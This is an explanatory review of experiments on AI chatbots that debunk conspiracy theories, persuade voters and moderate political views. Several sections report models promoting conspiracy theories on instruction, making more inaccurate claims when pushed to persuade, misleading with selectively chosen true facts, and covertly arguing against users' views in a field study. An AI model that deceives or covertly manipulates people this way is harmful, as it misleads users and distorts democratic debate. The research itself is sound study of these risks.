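# Could shared AI chatbots reduce political polarization? Evidence from persuasion and conspiracy-belief experiments

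## The 2024 experiment that reduced belief in conspiracy theories

Political polarization is the division of a society into opposing camps, and researchers measure it in two ways. Issue polarization is the distance between the camps' positions on a policy or a question of fact, such as whether fraud decided an election. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of people in the other party, however far apart the camps are on the issues. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) describes a rise in both over recent years. Depolarization means a fall in either one, and one can change without the other.

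Could a shared chatbot, used and trusted by people of opposing parties, bring about such a fall? A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on a vast body of writing to predict text. Further training, called post-training, shapes how the model answers. Whoever deploys the chatbot can then steer it with written instructions, called a prompt.

People often give different answers when asked the same question twice, so testing a chatbot's influence requires a comparison group. A randomized experiment assigns some participants by chance to discuss the belief in question with the chatbot and others, the control group, to discuss a harmless topic such as pets. Both groups use the same chatbot and take the same survey, so any difference in how much their beliefs change must come from the topic of conversation. On a 0–100 belief scale, that difference is the effect in percentage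 points.

Much of the hope for a shared chatbot comes from one experiment. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in *Science*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reported that a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth. Conspiracy theories explain events as the work of powerful people plotting in secret, and psychologists often treat belief in them as a prime example of resistance to evidence. The usual explanation is that people want to believe these theories because they offer a feeling of control or certainty, or a tie to a group. Costello and his co-authors suspected instead that believers often know a great deal about their theory and have different reasons for believing it, most of which a standard rebuttal doesn't address. A language model can respond to the reasons a particular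 person gives.

### How the experiment worked

Participants first described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each response into one sentence stating the theory (the focal belief). Participants then rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis excluded anyone who didn't describe an actual conspiracy theory, rated the sentence below 50 or found it an inaccurate summary, so the results apply only to believers.

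The researchers then randomly assigned the believers to a treatment or control group. In the treatment group, the model held a debunking dialogue, in which it used evidence to argue against the focal belief. Its prompt contained the participant's theory, reasons and rating, and an instruction to "very effectively persuade" the person out of the belief. In the control group, the same model talked about the American medical system, whether cats or dogs are better, or the participant's experiences with firefighters. The researchers told everyone they were talking to an AI. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average, and the model's replies were often hundreds of words long. Afterwards, participants rated the same sentence again.

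The estimate comes from a simple regression:

belief after = a + b × treated + c × belief before

Here "treated" is 1 for people in the debunking dialogue and 0 for the control group, and b is the effect in percentage points. Including the earlier rating makes this a comparison between people who started at the same level.

Costello and colleagues ran this experiment twice in early 2024. In the first study, they also asked participants questions on 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the chatbot conversation. In the second, they dropped these questions because the list might have given participants ideas. They also blocked copying and pasting, to stop participants from using another chatbot to do the task.

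### What changed, and for whom

Belief in the focal theory fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first study (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7), and by 12.3 points more in the second (10.1 to 14.7). Relative to its initial level, belief fell by 21% and 19% in the treatment groups, compared with 1% and 3% in the control groups. In the first study, 27% of treated participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of controls. That is a large change for an eight-minute conversation, but nearly three quarters of the treated group still thought their theory was at least as likely to be true as false.

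Costello and colleagues followed up with the first group after ten days and again after two months, and detected no fading of the effect. About 14% of participants did not return, but even if all of them had gone back to their old belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

The dialogue also reduced politically charged beliefs. Among people who chose fraud in the 2020 US presidential election as their theory, belief fell by 10.6 points, with a wide interval of 5.5 to 15.7. For theories about the COVID-19 pandemic, it fell by 11.8 points. The effect spilled over to some extent to theories that nobody had discussed. Ratings of the well-known theories that participants initially believed fell by 9.4 points after treatment and 3.3 points after the control conversation, and a gap of about 5 points remained two months later.

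The chatbot is unlikely to have reduced belief in conspiracy theories by making things up. The researchers hired a professional fact-checker to review all 128 claims in a set of representative conversations covering the main types of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 of the claims true and one misleading, and found no liberal or conservative slant in any of them. This is a small sample from thousands of conversations.

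Neither political orientation nor political extremity consistently changed the size of the effect, but trust did. Belief in conspiracy theories fell more among people with more trust in generative AI, and among people with more trust in institutions. Even among participants with minimal trust in AI, the estimated drops ranged from about 7 to 14 points. If one party trusts a shared chatbot less than the other does, that party's false beliefs will probably shrink less.

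In the second study, treated participants became more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promote their old conspiracy theory, and more willing to ignore or argue with people who believe it. Both shifts were around 0.4 of a standard deviation. This is an encouraging sign that the new view had taken hold, but it is not a sign of reconciliation. Someone who gives up the election-fraud theory and then shuns neighbours who still believe it has moved on the issue while growing colder toward the people. The experiment did not measure affective polarization, so we cannot tell from it whether feelings between the parties improved or worsened.

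### The 2026 correction

In June 2026 *Science* issued an editorial expression of concern, a notice that alerts readers to a problem while the journal looks into it. Phelan (2026), in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, wrote that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently between the manuscript and the published analysis, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. According to the notice, the researchers reported that their corrected analysis matched the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

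Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the conclusions would change (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, 2026). Because he is an author, his view is less useful than that of Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who commented on the original paper but did not write it. Nyhan said in the same article that he and his students at Dartmouth College had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

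Costello, Pennycook and Rand deposited the corrected data on 29 September 2026. The data contain 2,094 screened records, 748 from the first study and 1,346 from the second, compared with the 2,190 participants reported in the original paper. The primary analyses use the 2,044 people with complete ratings before and after. The average reduction in belief is still about 20%. *Science* does not appear to have published the correction by early December 2026, so the only published figures for the individual studies are the 2024 article's reductions of 16.8 and 12.3 points. These may shift a little, but a large revision would be surprising because the sample is only about 4% smaller and the overall result is the same.

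### Why the conversations worked

An eight-minute conversation with an AI might reduce belief for reasons other than the facts it presents. The AI is also polite and novel, gives people undivided attention, and may seem neutral. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025), in *Just the facts*, tried to separate these factors by running eight versions of the debunking dialogue with 1,297 people. Belief still fell when they told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds, when they asked participants to debate it, when the AI gave information without otherwise trying to persuade, or when it kept its answers short. The effect disappeared only when the prompt told the model to persuade without presenting any counterevidence. Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational, evidence-based approach.

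If the evidence is what persuades people, it should matter less who presents it. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this by telling some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". A newer OpenAI model, GPT-4o, wrote every reply. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, and confidence in other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscientific claims, fell by 5. The results did not detectably differ between the two groups. In the "expert" group, 21% suspected they were talking to an AI, but excluding them did not change the result.

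Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), who had no ties to the original team, got a different result in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They recruited 554 people in the United States and Britain from a pool with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 argue against their theories about the pandemic. Compared with a control conversation, belief fell by 7.9 points when participants knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points when they thought it was a person. Participants also rated the supposed person as more neutral than the AI. The researchers had expected belief to fall more, and neutrality ratings to be higher, when participants knew it was an AI.

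This result needs caution because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which may have left the more credulous ones in that group, and because participants rated neutrality only after the argument was over. Still, the finding matters for shared chatbots, since part of their appeal is the idea that a machine belongs to neither party and so will look impartial to both. Boissin and colleagues' experiment suggests that debunking does not need that advantage. Ballot and colleagues' experiment suggests that, at least on health, it may have become a disadvantage by the time they ran the study. In both experiments, people who knew that they were talking to an AI still changed their minds.

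Facts alone probably don't fully explain why belief fell. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, published in a Harvard misinformation journal, describes a chatbot that offered no facts and only asked people for their reasons and then their doubts. Belief fell after those conversations, and also when people reflected on their reasons or doubts without a chatbot. But the study compared people with themselves a few minutes earlier, not with a group that talked about something unrelated, and it selected participants who had rated a theory between 6 and 9 out of 10. High ratings tend to fall when people give them a second time, so reflection may not have caused all of the drop. Confidence in ordinary claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, dropped about as much. Reflection may make people less sure of things in general, whereas counterevidence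 moves them away from a particular claim. Ratings did not change among the most conspiracy-minded participants.

### Antisemitism, election denial and breaking news

Most conspiracy theories that participants describe in these experiments have little to do with party politics. The follow-up studies most relevant to polarization targeted beliefs tied to hostility toward a group or to a current political dispute.

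In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, an Anti-Defamation League report, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory. A debunking dialogue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered belief by 13.1 points more than a control conversation about working from home. It also lowered belief by 9.3 points more than a message telling participants, without any argument, that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. This second comparison helps address the concern that participants in survey experiments report whatever they think the researchers want, because the message made the researchers' wishes just as plain but had a much smaller effect. About half of the reduction remained after a month, a faster decay than in the 2024 experiment.

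Rabb and colleagues also measured how favorably participants felt toward Jews, not only what they believed about them. The dialogue made no significant difference to favorability across the whole sample, but among the 266 people who began with an unfavorable view, favorability rose by 7.3 points. So correcting a false belief about a group can soften dislike of it. This may not carry over to Democrats and Republicans, because party dislike may rest less on factual error. The dialogue was also somewhat less effective for the most conspiratorial and most antisemitic participants.

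Election denial is the closest test of a belief that divides the parties, and the chatbot's effect on it was small. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran two experiments before the 2024 election with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. One version of the chatbot answered each person's specific claims with information. A second version also fitted its arguments to the person's values, which made no significant difference. According to the paper's supplement, the information-based dialogue lowered confidence in the participant's own claim by a little over 4 points, and belief that fraud had changed the outcome by between 3.5 and 4 points. Both drops are well under half of the 10.6 points reported for election fraud in the 2024 paper.

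The gap seems more likely to come from using an all-Republican sample, questioned as the next election approached, than from where the participants were recruited, though no experiment has isolated this cause. Both experiments used the survey supplier Lucid, whose participants tend to be less attentive, but a supplementary study by the 2024 team also used Lucid and still found that belief fell by 11 points across theories of all kinds.

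Hopkins and colleagues also measured affective polarization and found no significant change in either experiment. The estimated drops for the information-based dialogue were 0.6 and 3.5 points, and the second could reflect a modest real effect. On this evidence, a chatbot can make Republicans slightly less sure that the election was stolen without making them noticeably warmer toward Democrats.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the dialogue on theories so new that there was hardly any evidence to cite. The experiments began within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within a week of the attempt on Trump, 38% of Americans had heard that Democratic operatives planned it, and 12% believed it. The dialogue lowered belief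 in participants' own theories by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment (472 people) and 7.5 points in the Kirk experiment (1,042 people). These reductions were 5.6 and 6.5 points larger than those from a static list of the known facts. Republicans held the theories more strongly to begin with, but there was no reliable difference between the parties in how much belief fell.

In the Trump conversations, the model had few facts to work with, so it relied less on evidence than in debates about older theories and more on advising people to wait, asking questions, and pointing to credible sources. The smaller effects are consistent with the view that counterevidence is the main reason the dialogues work, but the presence of any effect suggests that careful reasoning about missing evidence can partly substitute for it. It is less certain whether the dialogues give lasting protection. Two months later,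 participants from the Trump dialogues were less inclined to suspect hidden truths behind a second attempt on Trump's life. The Kirk dialogues had no significant effect on belief in theories about a later attack on a church in Michigan, although participants' general belief in conspiracy theories was about 3 points lower.

### How far the results reach

Nearly all of these participants were Americans who take online surveys for pay, and they talked to the chatbot as part of the survey, so the experiment does not show whether believers would seek out such a conversation on their own. Costello, Pennycook and Rand doubted that many entrenched believers would, and noted that they had not tested people who take part in conspiracy-related groups or events.

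The topics discussed in the 2024 experiment also limit what it shows about polarization. By Ballot and colleagues' count, the most common was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, at 15% of the theories discussed. Talking someone out of a conspiracy theory about the assassination does little to bring the parties together, because a correction narrows issue polarization only where one party holds the false belief more than the other does.

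The most serious limit of the debunking experiments is that the researchers decided beforehand that the belief was wrong and told the chatbot which way to argue. That is easy to defend for Holocaust denial, but fact-checking can't settle how high taxes should be or how many immigrants to admit, and somebody still has to write the instructions. The 2024 data contain one small hint that true beliefs are harder to argue people out of. A few participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra program, and the chatbot, given the same instructions, had no significant effect on their belief. These were a few dozen people at most, and the estimate is extremely imprecise. This offers little protection against a chatbot instructed to promote conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes experiments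 in which the model argued for the theory and belief increased.

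## How chatbots persuade, and whether it works for any side

A chatbot that can talk someone out of a conspiracy theory can presumably also persuade people to support a tax cut or a candidate, or to believe a false rumor. If it does all of these equally well, the value of a shared chatbot depends heavily on who writes its instructions.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of that skill, with 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the United Kingdom. The test covered 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. In the treatment group, a model then argued for a position assigned in its prompt. Overall, these positions favored neither left nor right. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants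 could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted nine minutes.

The conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points on average, and by 15.2 points among people who began by disagreeing. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, about two thirds of the shift produced by conversations with the same model. One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the initial shift, whereas the 2024 conspiracy experiment detected no decay over two months.

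### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model adds 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Post-training mattered more. Two releases of GPT-4o that apparently differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart.

The researchers also did their own post-training. They used more than 56,000 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would shift a user's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and used the one the second model scored highest. This method added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of freely available models, but only about 0.6 points to the effect of the leading commercial models. It also made a model with only 8 billion parameters at least as persuasive as the August 2024 release of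 GPT-4o. A group without the resources of a large AI company could therefore build a persuasive chatbot.

Personalization had a much smaller effect than many people had feared after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy said it had targeted voters using their personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial rating and reasons, and trained others on data that included age, gender and party. On average, personalization added 0.43 points. Every chatbot in the experiment could respond to whatever the participant wrote, so the result shows only that background information adds little to that.

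The prompt made a bigger difference. Each model received one of eight instructions, the plainest being "Be as persuasive as you can." Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's own experiences, have a good record among human campaigners but did worse here than the plain instruction. Appeals to values also did not significantly improve the results of Hopkins and colleagues' chatbot for Republicans who doubted the 2020 election.

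### Information density and its cost

To find out why the factual prompt worked, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims the chatbot made in each conversation, a measure they call information density. "Rents rose by 8% last year" would count, but "tenants deserve better" would not. Chatbots were more persuasive under prompts that produced more claims, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and for 75% among commercial models.

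These are correlations, because the researchers randomized the models and prompts but not the number of claims. Something that accompanies claims, such as an air of expertise, could explain part of the effect. The explanation is still strong, because counterevidence was also the key to debunking.

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the methods that raised persuasion tended to lower accuracy. When the prompt told the March 2025 release of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points on average and by 26.1 among initial opponents. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which about 30%, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

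The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason chatbots persuade. With the total number of claims held constant, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive. Telling one model to use fabricated information didn't make it more persuasive either, but this is weak evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence that models can be both accurate and persuasive comes from a different kind of post-training, in which models imitated earlier successful conversations. Their accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points, and they were no less persuasive.

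### Three national elections

Opinions on a policy may be easier to move than loyalty to a candidate. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this in experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, which they ran during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. They randomly assigned participants to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates. The conversations lasted about six minutes, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

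The chatbots moved voters in both directions. In the United States, Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved toward her by almost 4 points on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved toward him by more than 2, the website Brewminate reported. The shifts in Canada and Poland were about 10 points, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a summary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Earlier campaign research found that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about. This may explain the smaller shifts in the United States, since few Americans in 2024 were still undecided about Trump.

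Even the American shifts are larger than what campaigns usually get from video advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also compared chatbots with campaign advertisements, using newer models and 19,145 participants, and found that the models outperformed standard advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

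Lin and colleagues also checked the chatbots' claims. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents. A model can therefore argue for either side on request and still serve one side's voters worse. Inaccuracy may not explain the smaller pro-Trump effect, though, because the two chatbots addressed different voters about different candidates, and either difference could have produced the gap.

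### Whether the truth has an advantage

In most political disputes nobody can say which side is correct, so those experiments cannot show whether true positions are easier to argue for. Conspiracy theories allow a cleaner test. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. Because participants started out unsure, their belief had about equal room to rise or fall. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments false.

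In the first experiment, belief fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant. A second experiment found similar changes, a fall of 12.9 points and a rise of 11.9.

Participants also did not seem to notice that they were being misled. They rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as no more biased than the one that debunked it. They thought the promoting chatbot made stronger arguments and gave them more new information, and in the first experiment it raised their trust in AI slightly more. One likely reason is that these people already found the theory half credible, so the promoting chatbot agreed with them while the debunking chatbot contradicted them. If so, users' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a chatbot is telling the truth.

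Political identification, social conservatism and economic conservatism were not reliably associated with how far participants moved. People who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the chatbot argued. Since debunking also works better on people who trust AI, the trust that a shared chatbot needs to correct false beliefs would also help it spread them.

Debunking did have some advantages over promotion. It was more likely to produce large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more after debunking, compared with 7% when the chatbot promoted the theory. The difference was larger for what people were willing to say in public. In a fourth experiment, participants drafted a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the share who would post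 in favor of the theory by 23.9 percentage points, while promotion had little effect on posting even when it changed private belief. Perhaps people are more careful when their reputation is at stake, though participants didn't have to publish anything.

Corrections also worked. After the first experiment's pro-conspiracy conversations, a second chatbot told participants that the first had misled them, then rebutted its false claims. Belief dropped by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. Conditions were favorable, since every participant immediately received a correction of the exact claims they had heard, while someone misled outside an experiment may never receive one.

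When the prompt told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, the pro-conspiracy effect shrank to 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points. In about 15% of the conversations meant to promote a theory, the model did not argue for the theory and often argued against it, and belief fell. When it did promote the theory, it was only 64% as effective as without the instruction. It could still persuade because a chatbot can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, which checking each claim separately would not catch.

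Costello and colleagues also compared four newer models without the accuracy instruction. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by between 16 and 23 points. GPT-5.2 got the same instruction but usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points. So developers can build in a preference for truth, but the developers of the other three models had not done so to any great extent.

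### Expert persuaders and everyday conversations

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader across 18,978 text conversations. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and the elite debaters included four world champions, who chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000.

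| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

After 43 of the debaters practiced against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, it still beat them by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI match the debaters by writing replies of about 50 words and waiting about 90 seconds before sending them. Its fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, which supports the explanation that the AI had been more persuasive because it fit more information into each conversation. Participants were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the claims were inaccurate.

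The AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. Participants could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something else. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also describes sizable effects on political behavior. But Hackenburg and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that a conversation's effect on attitudes can be unrelated to its effect on actions, so we can't infer from a shift on an opinion scale how many people will vote differently.

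Most of the change in opinion did not last. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

A field experiment suggests that chatbots persuade far less in daily life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation.

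On a policy question with two possible answers, those shifts amount to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 21 points cannot be compared with the 9.4 points in the *Science* experiments, because the first figure measures a change in the share of people on one side of a question, while the second measures movement along a 0–100 scale. In standard deviations, the open conversation had more than ten times the effect of the covert campaign.

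The most obvious explanation for the gap is exposure. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. A paid survey guarantees that participants receive the message. The covert chatbot could deliver its message only when the user raised the subject, and many people may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot.

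The covert chatbot probably also made a weaker case when it had the chance to argue. It could fit only a few claims into an ordinary answer without being noticed, and it could not press the point. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models persuaded people when explicitly told to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect when they gave information in their usual way. A covert arguer falls somewhere between the two. The effect of the covert arguments may also have faded, because some would have been weeks old by the end, while the open conversation came last.

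Hiding its aim is unlikely to have made the covert chatbot less persuasive. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in *Just the facts* that warning people of the chatbot's aim did not detectably weaken debunking, while *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Cost estimates also suggest that reaching people is the hard part. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for chatbots, including the cost of getting people's attention, against $100 for traditional campaigning. Chatbots are therefore cheaper, but not dramatically so. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all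 the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies. But a covert campaign that moved opinion by one point would be very hard to spot, so the absence of visible cases is weak evidence that no such persuasion is happening.

The field experiment tested one policy and one way of raising it. It is weaker evidence about people who ask a chatbot directly what to think of a tax or a candidate, because they start the open conversation themselves. A shared chatbot could do little to correct false beliefs unless people in both parties asked it such questions, but a biased chatbot would also have the most influence in those conversations.

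## Experiments that measured political polarization directly

Most of the experiments described so far measured how much a chatbot changed people's opinions, not how far apart the opposing groups were afterwards. Persuasion can narrow that gap, widen it or leave it unchanged. In the hypothetical example below, a policy has equal numbers of supporters, who rate their agreement with it at 80 on a 0–100 scale, and opponents, who rate theirs at 20. The figures show how three kinds of chatbot might change those ratings.

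| What the chatbot does | Supporters | Opponents | Gap | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any conversation | 80 | 20 | 60 | 50 |
| Argues for the policy with everyone | 84 | 35 | 49 | 59.5 |
| Argues against each user's own side | 70 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Flatters each user's own side | 84 | 16 | 68 | 50 |

The chatbot that argues for the policy narrows the gap by 11 points, because opponents move more than supporters, as they tended to in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. But it also raises average support by 9.5 points, which favors the side its operator chose. The flattering chatbot widens the gap by 8 points but leaves the average unchanged, so a study that tracked only average opinion would find no effect. Only the chatbot that argues against each user's side brings the groups closer without favoring either.

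Real conversations with chatbots can also change opinions without reducing polarization. *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, by Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, describes an experiment in which over 4,000 Americans talked with one of six leading models about a policy issue or, in the control group, about travel. Their paper, *DeliberationBench* (2026), compares the resulting opinion shifts with those from deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced briefings, talk in small groups and question experts. It treats similar shifts as a first sign that a chatbot's influence is healthy. Opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls. The polls on US policy had also reduced partisan polarization, but the chatbot conversations did not.

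### Arguing people toward the middle

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, told a chatbot to make people's positions more moderate. In the first of two experiments, 811 Americans rated how much the next US administration should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) through 4 (keep the current level) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). The experiment excluded people who chose 4, and the others talked with GPT-4o for up to six minutes. In the treatment group, the prompt told the model to persuade participants to choose 4 and supplied fact-checked arguments to use with each side. The control group also discussed Ukraine, but the prompt told the model to make participants feel validated and more confident in their view.

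The main measure was each answer's distance from the midpoint, |answer − 4|, which fell by 0.39 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. That would be about 6.5 points on a 0–100 scale, so Walter's headline figure of 20 percentage points is not comparable with the effects in earlier sections. The gap between the average liberal and the average conservative, a more direct measure of issue polarization, shrank by 15% in the treatment group, from 1.86 to 1.58 points. It did not change in the control group, so a few minutes of validation apparently did not widen the gap. Most people in both groups kept their original answer.

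The effect was still statistically significant a month later, when 70% of participants answered a follow-up survey. Walter had sent the survey from a different account and changed its appearance so that people wouldn't connect it with the experiment. This makes it less likely that they gave the answer they thought the researcher wanted.

Someone has to decide which position counts as the middle before a chatbot can argue for it. In an earlier draft, Walter called the choice of current aid levels as the unpolarized position debatable, and defended it partly by noting that it was the most popular answer before the exclusions. Keeping aid at current levels is also a policy that someone could want to promote. Arguing for the midpoint left average opinion unchanged in the hypothetical example, but it could shift the average if one side is larger or easier to move. In this experiment, people with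 stronger pro-Ukraine views were more likely to moderate them.

In two experiments with 1,035 Americans, Hruschka and Appel had GPT-4o-mini argue against each participant's most extreme view on Ukraine, the budget deficit, guns or energy, rather than promote a compromise. A control group talked to it about firefighters. The experiments again measured how far participants' views were from the midpoint, this time on an 11-point scale. Participants started about 4 points away, out of a possible 5. Across the two experiments, the counterarguments reduced that distance by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation compared with the control conversation. The reduction was almost the same whether the chatbot argued bluntly or acknowledged the participant's view and asked questions.

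Hruschka and Appel limited the experiments to issues where they thought movement toward the center was desirable. They argued that depolarization is not a worthwhile goal when one side holds racist or otherwise antidemocratic views.

### Comparisons with human persuaders and plain text

In the second experiment, Walter tested whether a chatbot is needed to moderate people's views. The 838 participants in the comparison rated the statement that the United States should admit fewer immigrants each year. One group talked to GPT-4o, and another talked to a participant from the opposite side, who could earn $1 by moving them toward the midpoint. A third group only read the list of arguments for both sides that the chatbot and human persuaders had been given.

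All three groups moved toward the midpoint. The text produced the largest reduction, followed by the chatbot and then the human persuaders, whose effect was not statistically significant. The differences between the groups were not significant either. There was no untreated group, so some of the movement may have occurred only because people who give extreme ratings usually give less extreme ones the second time. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer a chatbot to a page of balanced arguments, and it is weaker evidence than the Ukraine experiment that any of the three works.

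This result differs from Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that conversations persuade more than written messages, but the studies had different goals. A list of arguments for both sides may be well suited to moderating people's views, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' written message argued for one position. Each additional argument in Walter's AI conversations was also associated with less movement toward the midpoint, while Hackenburg and colleagues found more persuasion where chatbots made more factual claims. But Walter's chatbot may have kept producing arguments because some people were resisting it.

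Participants enjoyed the chatbot more than either alternative and felt that it addressed their concerns better. Neither enjoyment nor feeling that their concerns were addressed predicted how much participants' views changed once Walter accounted for what they had learned and how much they trusted the source. Enjoyment could still matter outside an experiment, where people can stop reading a list of arguments partway through.

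### Having users do the reasoning

A chatbot could avoid taking a position by asking questions instead of making arguments. *Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, describes two experiments with 5,000 participants in which a chatbot used Socratic dialogue to draw out people's reasons for their views. The trial registration, *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley, 2025), specifies that the model should ask open-ended questions without offering opinions or direct answers. Participants rated their position on the issue from −5 to +5, and the researchers checked whether they moved from the extremes toward the middle.

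The first experiment was about gun restrictions for people with mental illness. Talking to the Socratic chatbot moderated extreme positions more than writing a reflective paragraph, talking to a chatbot about one's emotions, or having a chatbot correct one's grammar. Unlike the results of the "street epistemologist" study, these comparisons suggest that the questions had an effect beyond that of time to reflect or contact with an AI.

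In the second experiment, which covered abortion, handguns and voter identification, participants with extreme views again became more moderate than those who got help with grammar. They also gave more to causes associated with the other side and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The effect was largest on abortion, where the parties had initially agreed most, and was concentrated among people who were less confident in their views. Only some of the effects remained after a month, and there was little spillover to issues participants had not discussed.

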